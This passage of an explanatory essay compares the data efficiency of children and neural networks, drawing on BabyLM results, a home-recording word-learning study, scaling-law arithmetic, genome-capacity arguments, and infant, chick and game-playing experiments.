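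Most of the winning methods changed the network's design or what it has to predict. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. In 2025 the most accurate new entry with 100 million words was a diffusion model, which learns to restore passages with many words hidden. In the 10-million-word contest, the most accurate model concentrated on filling in the words that were hardest for it to predict. Progress has slowed, though. The 2025 diffusion model scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while versions of the previous year's GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limits, scored up to 63.0. The winner of the smaller contest beat GPT-BERT by one point.

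Training methods that imitate childhood have not helped models much. The most popular is *curriculum learning*, in which a model trains on easy text before hard text. Many teams tried it in 2023, and Warstadt and colleagues found that it mostly failed to help. In 2025 it was again the most common approach but not among the most effective.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a collection of pictures with text that the organisers released for that round. No entry that year beat the organisers' own image-and-text models, and neither did the only image-and-text entry in 2025. Another contest let a small model learn from a larger "teacher" model that could score or correct its writing. The winner averaged 37.6 across all tests, compared with 37.3 for the organisers' example and 43.5 for the best model that learned from text without a teacher.

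These failures suggest that adding a child-like feature to gradient descent doesn't reliably reduce the amount of text it needs. They don't prove that order, sights and conversation are useless to children. Captioned photographs from the internet are a poor substitute for seeing a cup while someone says "cup", and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for handling images may have held entrants back.

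BabyLM models also lack abilities that young children have. In-context learning does not develop reliably with so little text. The internal mechanism behind it, *induction heads*, lets a model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they did little better than guessing.

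The 2026 round keeps both word limits. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) and the organisers' website, BabyLM, it adds a contest for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese, and no longer has separate contests for images and teachers. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report from the 10-million-word contest, notes that the task does not require fully simulating a child.

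### Eight children and eight models

A team at Princeton has come much closer to such a simulation. They installed cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day, typically for more than two and a half years (*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, 2026). In *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March, they trained eight separate models, each on the speech recorded around a different child. *Science* has since published the study, and Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni's summary of the published version in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* (2026) agrees with the preprint on the design and the main results.

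Software transcribed all the speech near each child, between 6 and 27 million words per child. One child, called Coral in the study, heard about 10 million words a year, more than the usual range of 2 to 7 million.

Each model started with random weights and no knowledge of sounds or words. One part learned to sort 20-millisecond slices of speech into 512 types, and another learned to predict which type would come next. The researchers trained both parts by gradient descent, but fed in the speech one day at a time, in its original order, starting with two hours a day and rising to eight by the age of 14 months. At the end of each simulated day, the model went over samples of earlier speech, mostly from recent days. This *replay* is meant to imitate what may happen in sleep.

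After 12 to 15 simulated months, the models had units that corresponded to an average of 37.5 of the 39 English speech sounds. By then they had begun to learn words. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. They compared the models' progress with CDI checklists, on which parents marked the words their child understood. The children came to understand half of the 649 words at ages ranging from 12 to 22 months. Across milestones from 10% to 90% of the list, the models' timing differed from the children's by 22 days on average, with individual averages from 15 to 56 days.

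Raviv and colleagues also trained Coral's model on only part of each day's speech.

| Share of Coral's daily speech | Checklist words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% (just under an hour) | None |
| 30% (about 2.6 hours) | 80 of 649 |
| 70% | About 90% of the full-data total |
| 100% (up to 8 hours) | Nearly all |

Replay mattered just as much. When the model went through only one to five days' worth of speech for each day of recordings, it hardly learned any words. It needed about 25 to 30 days' worth, and more made little difference.

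The 22-day figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted three settings for each child, which built in much of the agreement. The age at which the child understood 50 words determined how often the weights changed, and the age at which the child knew half the list determined when the word-learning part started learning quickly. The researchers also tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 daily exposures and kept whichever fitted the child best. The curve they drew through each child's word counts has a known ceiling and only two free numbers, so two ages are enough to determine it. The settings don't force the model to follow that curve exactly, and the model started learning somewhat late and then learned too fast.

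Part of the comparison also relies on extrapolation. The parents' reports of which words their children understood end at 16 months, and the researchers extended the curves from there. They did the same for three of the models, whose recordings ended early.

The input was also cleaner than what a baby hears. The home recordings were full of noise and echoes, so the researchers had a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts in eight women's voices, one of them modelled on the child's mother. The model did not have to separate speech from the sound of a running tap, or one voice from another when two people talked at once. But the synthetic speech lacked the natural intonation that may help children find words.

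The model also learned less about each word than a child does. A toddler who understands "dog" can look at the right animal. The model only has to predict when the sounds of "dog" are likely to come next, and its only information about dogs comes from speech. Even if both reach 300 words in the same month, the model has only learned to recognize 300 sequences of sound.

The result for the 10% diet suggests that this model needs more speech than a child does to learn words. A tenth of Coral's speech is about a million words a year, close to Frank's lower bound for real children, who do learn to talk. The model learned no checklist words from that amount. It might have done better with settings chosen for the smaller amount, so zero probably understates what it can learn. The model also needs a lot of replay. With eight hours of speech a day and 25 exposures, it goes over 192 hours of old speech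 every night. A child who slept for twelve hours would have to replay it at 16 times normal speed.

Still, the study shows that the talk in an ordinary home contains enough regularity for gradient descent, starting from random weights, to find the sounds of English and thousands of its words. Before the study, researchers could only argue about whether this was true.

### Bigger models and less data

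A common explanation for why models need more text than people is that the models are too small. Patel puts the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from the same text, so if a synapse is equivalent to roughly one parameter, a model the size of a brain might need no more text than a person.

A formula from 2022 allows a rough test. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with

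L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited data. A, B, α (alpha) and β (beta) are constants.

Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. At the best balance, making the model 1% bigger and the text 1% smaller changes nothing, which means that

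α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The model term is then β/α times as large as the data term. If the model became infinitely large, its term would disappear, and the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α with the loss unchanged. Since the data term shrinks in proportion to D^β, the amount of text could fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With DeepMind's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this is 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the original data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's constants did not fit it well. The values they estimated, 0.348 and 0.366, give a factor of 7.1, which makes the prospects for large models slightly worse.

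Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built based on this work, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the newer constants, an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match it. Converted to words, that is still about 1,400 times BabyLM's limit of 100 million words for a whole childhood. Patel uses the same argument and concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve.

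The factor of seven or eight applies only to models with the best balance of size and text. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. For this model, the model term is more than five times the data term, and an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 1/170 of the text. That is still 90 billion tokens, almost 700 times as many as a child gets. But part of the ratio between a small model's training text and a child's words comes from the developer's decision to save on running costs, not from inefficient learning.

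This extrapolation is uncertain. DeepMind's models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. An infinite model is far outside that range, and so is the amount of text a child gets, which is about a fortieth of the smallest amount DeepMind used. The formula also assumes that the model term and the data term add up. This may not hold for a huge model trained on very little text, because the model could memorise the text instead of learning from it. Finally, the loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to whether it could learn a board game.

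The calculation is good evidence that making today's models bigger, and changing nothing else, would not reduce the data they need to the amount a child gets. It is weak evidence about other ways of training, because its constants apply to one method, in which the model goes through each text about once.

### Repeated text and extra computation

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a language model on the same text four times was almost as good as training it once on four times as much text. Each further pass helped less, and eventually more repetition didn't help at all.

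In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how well language models could do with only 200 million tokens of text, about 150 million words, but unlimited computing power. With the usual methods, making the models larger or training them on more passes through the text eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised the text. The researchers prevented this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times as strong as normal. They also trained many models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that combining an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would do as well as the usual method with 5.2 times as much text.

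This is a better guide to children than DeepMind's formula, because the amount of text is close to what a child encounters. Like the formula, it suggests that extra computing power is worth several times as much text, but not thousands of times as much.

In 2025 Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues showed that diffusion models keep improving over many more passes through the same text than ordinary language models do, and overtake them when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Training hides different words on each pass, so the model has to make new predictions from the same sentence. This may be why a diffusion model did well in BabyLM, although the ten-pass limit left it little room to benefit.

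Models can also generate extra training text from the text they have. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce new documents on the same subjects. Adding these produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Lee and colleagues (2026) used no text in the first stage of training, when their model learned to predict patterns on a grid that changed according to simple hidden rules. The model then needed 1.4 to 1.6 times fewer steps to learn language, and it did better than a model that had started on ten times as much ordinary web text.

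Multiplying these savings together would overstate the total, because several of them get more out of the same sentences. Even a combined hundredfold saving would leave a large gap between a child and a model that needs trillions of tokens. But until recently developers had little reason to look for such savings, because new text cost less than the computing power needed to train more thoroughly on old text.

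### The dispute over the size of the gap

Besides comparing word counts, Patel argued in June 2026 that AI has improved mainly because developers supply more and better data, not because models learn more from each example. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce worked examples for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. According to Patel, this reliance on data also explains why rivals catch up within months. They can copy a leading model's data by collecting its answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way.

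Others reply that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of lessons but has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A driving network that starts with random weights has to learn all of that from driving data. Patel anticipates this objection and says that, even counting the sixteen years, self-driving companies have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

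That figure depends on the company. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver. At 25 miles an hour, this is 8 million hours, or about 90 times the waking hours of a sixteen-year-old. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at the same speed is over 4,000 times. Both numbers differ from the amount of training data, because Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles and Tesla does not use every mile its customers drive. The network also has to be small enough to run on a computer inside the car, and a smaller network needs more data to perform as well.

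The objection about earlier experience is much weaker for language. A newborn and an untrained model both start without knowing any words, and the usual comparison counts everything the child hears from birth. Anyone who still attributes the gap to an unfair comparison has to point to what evolution built into the child, or to what the child sees and touches. Patel rejects both explanations, arguing that the genome is too small to hold a trained network and that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else.

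Critics also point out that companies may train a model on more data than it needs. If text is cheap and a model will serve millions of customers, it makes sense to train it on everything available. Patel accepts this reasoning about costs. The trillions of tokens are therefore only an upper limit on what gradient descent requires, and experiments with little data are needed to find out how much less would be enough.

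Critics can find an encouraging example in video games. In 2024 Shengjie Wang and colleagues presented EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of how a game works, uses it to plan, and reuses past experience. After about two hours of play, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly on games that need long exploration before any reward, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points compared with about 70,000 for people.

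Patel's argument is strongest for models that have already finished pretraining. They no longer start from nothing, yet they still seem to need thousands of examples to learn a new professional skill, whereas an educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a programming language. The job advertisements Patel cites don't show how few examples would have been enough. A trained model can also often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after a single example in its input, but this in-context learning doesn't change the weights and doesn't last. When a model has to store a new skill in its weights, gradient descent does look slow compared with a person.

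The gap also differs a great deal between abilities. It has nearly closed on BLiMP's sentence pairs, where networks trained on 100 million words or fewer score within a few points of adults. For in-context learning, the gap is larger. Induction heads, which find and continue repeated patterns, appear after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while a five-year-old who can learn the rules of a new game has heard about 10 to 35 million words. That makes the gap roughly 50- to 400-fold, and probably more because continuing a pattern is much simpler than learning a game, but still far below a million-fold. The remaining trillions of tokens go largely towards things that five-year-olds can't do, such as writing software and answering questions about tax law in dozens of languages.

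## What each learner starts with

Engineers usually start a network with random weights. A newborn's brain already has much structure, and many people credit evolution with the child's ability to learn from so little. The human genome is far too small to store anything like the weights of a trained network, but it can hold rules for wiring a brain and for learning. Newborn animals also have expectations about objects that don't come from anything they experienced after birth. It is harder to say how much this inherited structure speeds up a child's learning, because older children and adults owe much of their speed to knowledge they picked up earlier in life.

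### Three ways to match training with a life

In the usual comparison, gradient descent corresponds to a person's learning from birth onwards, and researchers' gradual improvements to network designs correspond to evolution. This *lifetime mapping* fits in that an untrained language model and a newborn both know no words, and both learn by changing connections. It does not explain why the child needs so much less data than the model.

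In a 2021 essay, the machine-learning researcher Giambattista Parascandolo proposed a different match, the *evolution mapping*, in which pretraining plays the role of evolution. Critics of neural networks often say that a two-year-old can recognise dogs after seeing two, while a network needs thousands. Parascandolo replies that the child's ancestors saw millions of dogs, and that those who were slow to recognise a wolf left fewer descendants. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman matches a person's lifetime with in-context learning. Evolution and pretraining come first, and both are slow and use a lot of resources. People and trained models can then learn a new skill from a handful of examples.

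Comparing training to evolution has serious problems, although it makes the trillions of tokens look less wasteful. A model can discuss Abraham Lincoln at the start of a conversation and a baby can't, as Buckman more or less concedes. A model also loses what it learns in context once the input is gone, whereas childhood changes the brain permanently. Children inherit their ancestors' genes but not their memories, so a great-grandmother's encounter with a wolf affects the child only if it affected who had children. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2025), adds that whatever evolution gave infants has very little to do with language, which is nearly all that language models train on.

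The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, combines the two. Animals are shaped by two nested processes: evolution changes the genome over generations, and learning changes synapses within a lifetime. A network has to get everything from training, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate, or as inaccurate, a name for training as "supervised learning". This *mixed mapping* explains why a trained model contains both general structure, which a child might partly inherit, and facts, which a child has to learn. Its weakness is that nobody can say how much of pretraining corresponds to evolution and how much to childhood, so the mapping can be made to fit a data gap of almost any size.

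### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Even storing one bit per synapse, to mark it as weak or strong, would take about 17,000 times that capacity.

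A small animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a yes-or-no table of which ones connect to which takes 302², or about 91,000, bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

The genome is too small for a literal version of the evolution mapping, in which a baby is born with something like pretrained weights. At two bytes per weight, even the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up 16 gigabytes, more than 20 times the size of the genome. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, an online essay, originally defended the evolution mapping, until a commenter argued from the size of the genome that about 99.9% of the information in human synapses must come from experience. The essay then withdrew most of its defense, but kept the reply that a short program can specify a great deal and that many synapses may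 be redundant.

Zador similarly notes that a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Inherited rules can also produce elaborate behaviour. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species, for example, still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Zador calls the limited size of the genome a *genomic bottleneck* and thinks it may be useful, because rules short enough to fit can't store details and must capture what is generally helpful.

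*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with two networks. The larger one, with about 600,000 weights, learned to recognise handwritten digits. The smaller one, with about 2,000, served as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, it output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to the trained weights, and used the small one to generate new starting weights. With the final generated weights, the large network got 94% of digits right before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network.

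So a compact set of rules can encode a skill. The researchers had hoped that the rules would also help with learning, but the results were mixed. In a larger network that sorted photographs, the inherited weights gave a head start but did not speed up learning after that. Weights inherited from a digit-recognition network slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, while the first layers of the photograph network helped with learning house numbers. The compression was about 300-fold, far less than the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need.

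A genome can also specify how to learn and what to aim for, which takes even less room. One known rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, which favours things that persist from one moment to the next. Aims can be equally simple. A newly hatched chick tries to stay close to the first conspicuous moving thing it sees, normally its mother, so it has to learn what she looks like. Patel is right that the genome is too small to hold a trained network, but inherited rules could still make learning many times faster.

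### When selection follows a gradient

Buckman also sees a mathematical link between the two processes: under a handful of assumptions, natural selection changes a trait in the direction of the gradient of fitness. Suppose half the animals in a population have a trait value of 9 and leave 1.9 surviving offspring each, while the other half have a value of 11 and leave 2.1. If offspring inherit the value exactly, the average in the next generation is (9 × 1.9 + 11 × 2.1)/4 = 10.05, so it has risen by 0.05. A formula from population genetics gives the same answer:

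change in average = genetic variance × (slope of fitness ÷ average fitness)

With a variance of 1, a slope of 0.1 offspring per unit and an average fitness of 2, the result is 1 × 0.1/2 = 0.05, where the variance acts as the learning rate.

In 1979 Russell Lande extended this to many traits at once, where the match is looser. If the same genes lengthen both arms and legs, and longer legs are a great advantage, arms may evolve to be longer even though shorter arms would be slightly better. Fitness still rises, but not by the steepest route.

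Natural selection approximates gradient ascent only when the population is large, traits are heritable, and variation is narrow enough that fitness is close to linear across it. In a small population, chance can outweigh selection. Sometimes the fitness landscape isn't fixed, because a trait's value depends on what others do. For example, a new way of finding food may help only while few animals use it.

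Selection is also a very inefficient way to find a slope. Each life gives one rough result for the whole genome, the number of offspring, whereas backpropagation gives a separate slope for every weight. Evolution also changes wiring rules rather than individual synapses, so even where it follows a gradient, it adjusts a different set of numbers from the ones that pretraining adjusts. Parascandolo accepts that the mechanisms are almost completely different and claims only that they play the same role.

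### What infants expect early

Babies younger than 8 or 9 months don't search for hidden objects, so Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Looking-time experiments gave much lower ages. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, and then placed a box in its path. At four and a half months, infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box. However, the screen also moved farther in the impossible event. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that slightly older infants looked longer at the full swing even with no box.

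A rough sense of number appears earlier still. Newborns one to four days old can match sounds to pictures by number if the quantities differ by three to one, according to *Number-action coupling across the lifespan* (2026). Six-month-olds who have seen a series of pictures of 8 dots look longer at a picture of 16. Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (2008), in *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of three-month-olds and found different patterns when the number of objects changed than when the kind of object changed. Some psychologists suspect that infants in such studies respond to other visual cues that vary with number, though this explanation is less convincing when the infants have to match sounds with pictures.

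Expectations about agents seem to come somewhat later. In 1998 Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys and then swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place, as if they had expected the person to keep the same goal. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues found that one-year-olds who had watched a circle jump over a barrier looked longer if it still jumped once the barrier was gone.

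Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that humans are born with separate systems for objects, number and agents, which they call *core knowledge*. Their opponents think infants learn these things quickly, or that infants' long looks have simpler causes. The age at which an ability appears can't settle this alone. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) found that the brains of two-month-olds already distinguish categories of things they see, but by then an infant has spent hundreds of hours looking. The newborn number studies are better evidence for inborn knowledge, although they show only a coarse ability.

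Most people think such abilities appear later than they do. In *A cross-cultural investigation of people’s intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, adults guessed an average age of about two and a half years, while published looking-time studies suggest about ten weeks. This may be one reason why it seems natural to think of a baby as an untrained network.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

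Researchers can raise a chick, but not a baby, in an empty room, and chicks can see and walk on the day they hatch. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) kept eight chicks for four days in chambers where display walls showed a single moving object that never went behind anything. The object then disappeared behind one of two virtual screens. For the next minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding it. Seven of them also succeeded when a screen covered the object and carried it to one side.

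Four other chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times and never saw anything else. In the test, they still went to the screen where the object had vanished. A network trained to predict the next video frame would probably have learned the switch, because it happened every time.

The result suggests that experience after hatching did not create the chicks' expectation and could not easily remove it. But four chicks is a very small sample, and this experiment used only the simpler kind of hiding, in which a chick could succeed by going to where it last saw the object. Experience also matters, since chicks that see objects move in visible jumps do worse at finding hidden ones. Wood and colleagues also point out that the retina produces waves of activity before birth or hatching. These waves move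 smoothly, rather like objects, so they may give the visual system some training before the eyes open. People may also be less rigid than the chicks. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, found that a small amount of contrary evidence on a screen was enough for people to suspend such principles.

Researchers have directly compared chicks with networks on a different ability, recognising an object from a new angle. In an earlier experiment, 35 chicks grew up with one rotating object, seen from a limited range of angles, and could later recognise it from 11 new ranges. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around in them might see, and trained networks on the pictures.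 Most were *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so they can recognise a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. Guessing on the recognition test would give a score of 50%.

| Layers in the network | Score with random weights | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network did fairly well with random weights, so much of its performance came from its design alone. The smaller networks did worse before training and improved more with it. The angles that were hard for the chicks also tended to be hard for the networks that learned from the order of the pictures.

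*Vision transformers*, which are built like language models, have no such assumption about space. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found that they too matched the chicks, though convolutional networks did better. The researchers concluded that transformers need no more data than a newborn's visual system. That is true of the number of objects and rooms, but less clearly of the number of views. The transformers were trained on 80,000 pictures 100 times each, or 8 million views, while the researchers estimate that a newborn takes in about 3 million in its first week. The main test also added a final layer trained on labelled pictures of both objects from many angles, which the chicks never had. When the researchers removed the labels, most of the networks could still tell the familiar object from the new one.

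Later work showed that a supposedly general learner may need help. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), transformers grouped objects by colour before training and by shape after training in the simulated chamber. In further tests on video from people's head cameras, they switched to shape only if the researchers randomly altered the colours during training, turned some pictures grey, or used a filter that kept colour only in the centre of the picture, roughly as the human retina does. A bias towards shape over colour can therefore come from the eye, without inborn knowledge of shapes.

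### A video game in disguise

People bring learned knowledge to a new task as well as inborn knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured the effect of everything adults already know about how things look. They made a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and opens a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

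| What players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangers that looked like treats, and the reverse | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space patterned like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two ladders or platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
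| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

With every clue hidden, players needed about eleven times as long and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the true slowdown may be larger. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Times rose to about 3 minutes in separate versions that rotated the game by 90 degrees or reversed the keys.

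Dubey and colleagues also trained a network by reinforcement learning on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures disguised the objects. The network needed about 4 million in both cases. The disguise reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Some of the remaining advantage must come from knowledge that the textures didn't hide, such as the idea that a game has a goal, but the experiment can't show how much.

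Making similar things look different was the only disguise that slowed the network down, and it nearly doubled the training time. Dubey and colleagues think this is because the network's convolutional design relies on things that look alike behaving alike. Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people walked straight to a princess and missed hidden rewards, while a player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

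The experiment is good evidence that a fair comparison has to count what people learned before the task. It provides little evidence about the role of evolution, because people learn about keys and ladders after they are born.

### Giving networks a better start

The choice of random starting weights affects how a network learns. Saxe and colleagues showed theoretically that very small weights make a deep network learn in stages. Shuvaev and colleagues found that even the overall mix of values matters. When they shuffled the weights that their genome network had produced for a larger network, the larger network's score fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than usual.

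Researchers have tried to choose starting weights that give a model more human-like preferences. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths published a method based on *meta-learning*, which again puts one learning process inside another. They generated many small artificial languages, with simpler ones more common. A network learned each language from a few examples, and an outer round of gradient descent adjusted its starting weights so the next language would be easier to learn. The network could then learn new artificial languages from very few examples, much as people can. The method improved results only slightly on real speech to children.

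In another attempt, Lee and colleagues trained a model on grid patterns before training it on language. Most of the benefit disappeared when they reset the model's attention weights, which connect each token with earlier ones. This suggests that the model had learned from the patterns how to look for hidden rules in earlier tokens, which is closer to an inherited way of learning than to inherited knowledge.

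Others write the knowledge in by hand. A team led by Vikash Mansinghka at MIT entered a competition to build machines with the common sense of an infant. The team programmed its system with the assumption that agents have goals and plan how to reach them, and the system infers those goals from the agents' actions. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, it succeeded on 98% of tasks modelled on infant experiments. A built-in idea of goals is evidently enough for such tasks, but a baby might learn to pass the same tests by watching people for a few months.

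## Body, senses and self-chosen experience

Children partly decide what they learn from. When a baby turns its head, picks up a cup or crawls under a table, it changes what it will see next. A language model in pretraining gets the same text regardless of what it has learned so far.

Having a body might help a child learn language from few words in three ways. The child takes in much more data than the words alone, most of it through the eyes. The child's own actions may produce data that are easier to learn from. Seeing and handling things may also give words their meaning, which researchers call *grounding*. Blind children learn language well, which is strong evidence that the amount of sensory data does not explain why children need so few words. The idea that children's actions produce better data is more promising, but networks trained on recordings of a child's view have so far learned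 only some of the child's words.

### Fixed data and data that depend on the learner

Machine learning usually assumes that training examples are independent samples from a distribution that represents the real world, as Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018) explain in *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*. Pretraining looks for weights w that lower

L(w) = average of ℓ(w, x) over examples x from D

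Here ℓ is the loss on one example and D is the distribution of the training data. D stays the same as the weights change. For a learner that acts, the weights also affect behaviour, and behaviour affects which examples come next, so D becomes D(w):

L(w) = average of ℓ(w, x) over examples x from D(w)

A learner that chooses its own experience can lower its loss without learning, by choosing things that are easier to predict. Suppose a baby spends half its time looking at a blank wall, where its prediction loss is 1, and half looking out of a window, where the loss is 3. The average is 2. If the baby learns enough about the street to cut the window's loss to 2, the average falls to 1.5. But the average also falls to 1.5 if the baby learns nothing and looks out of the window only a quarter of the time. A learner that only minimized prediction error would end up staring at the wall. Neuroscientists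 call this the *dark room problem*, and it is a standard objection to theories in which the brain does nothing but reduce surprise.

Rewarding the learner for surprise has the opposite problem. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) points out that children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random, unlearnable things, such as the pattern of raindrops. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Deepak Pathak and colleagues saw this happen to a program that explored a maze and received rewards for its own prediction errors. The program made much slower progress when they put a television with random channels in the maze.

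A better rule is to look for things that are becoming more predictable. If the loss for rain stays at 3 while the loss for a new toy falls from 2.5 to 2, the learner should keep playing with the toy. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues gave a rule like this to a robot dog on a baby's play mat, and the robot moved from simple activities to more complicated ones. Infants may do something similar. In 2020 Francesco Poli, Sabine Hunnius and colleagues reported that eight-month-olds were more likely to look away from a sequence of pictures when they had little left to learn from it.

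Reinforcement learning fits the second formula, because the weights determine the system's actions and the actions determine what it experiences. This removes the formal difference but leaves much of the practical one. When developers train a language model this way, the model learns from its own answers, but the developers choose the problems. A model that learns to operate a computer comes closer to choosing its own experience, since each click affects the next screen.

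Robots come closer still to learning as people do. In 2022 Philipp Wu, Danijar Hafner and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back, and within about an hour of trial and error it learned to roll over, stand up and walk. But developers train many robots mainly on recordings of people performing tasks, and these are also a fixed dataset. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such data for a model it released in 2024. Few robots have so far spent much time among people in ordinary surroundings. A new $30 million centre led by the University of Texas will study robots in homes, cafes and elder-care residences. Oppenheimer reports that one of its aims is to find out whether robots can learn from their surroundings in some of the ways toddlers do.

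### Learning to move

Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play for *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012). The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, six hours of play would include about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. Children may learn a word from a few examples, but learning to walk takes far more practice. The robot learned faster, though it had four legs, a body that didn't grow and a much easier task than crossing a room full of toys.

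Walking seems at first to be a setback for infants. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) compared experienced crawlers with infants who had just started to walk.

| Average per hour | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |
| Trips to fetch a distant object | 4 | 12 |
| Times carrying an object | 6 | 43 |

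The first three rows describe 12-month-olds and the others 13-month-olds. New walkers fall almost twice as often as crawlers, but they also move much more, so they fall less over the same distance: about 11 times per 100 metres, compared with 17 for crawlers. Walking immediately takes infants to more places and frees their hands, which gives them a reason to continue even while they are bad at it.

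Walking also changes what other people say to infants. Crawlers usually hold up a toy and wait, while walkers often carry it to their mothers. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that mothers tend to respond to a held-up toy with "thank you" or a description, and to a toy brought to them with something to do, such as "read the book". Mothers responded the same way to the few crawlers who brought them a toy as they did to walkers, so the child's action seems to matter more than its age or ability to walk.

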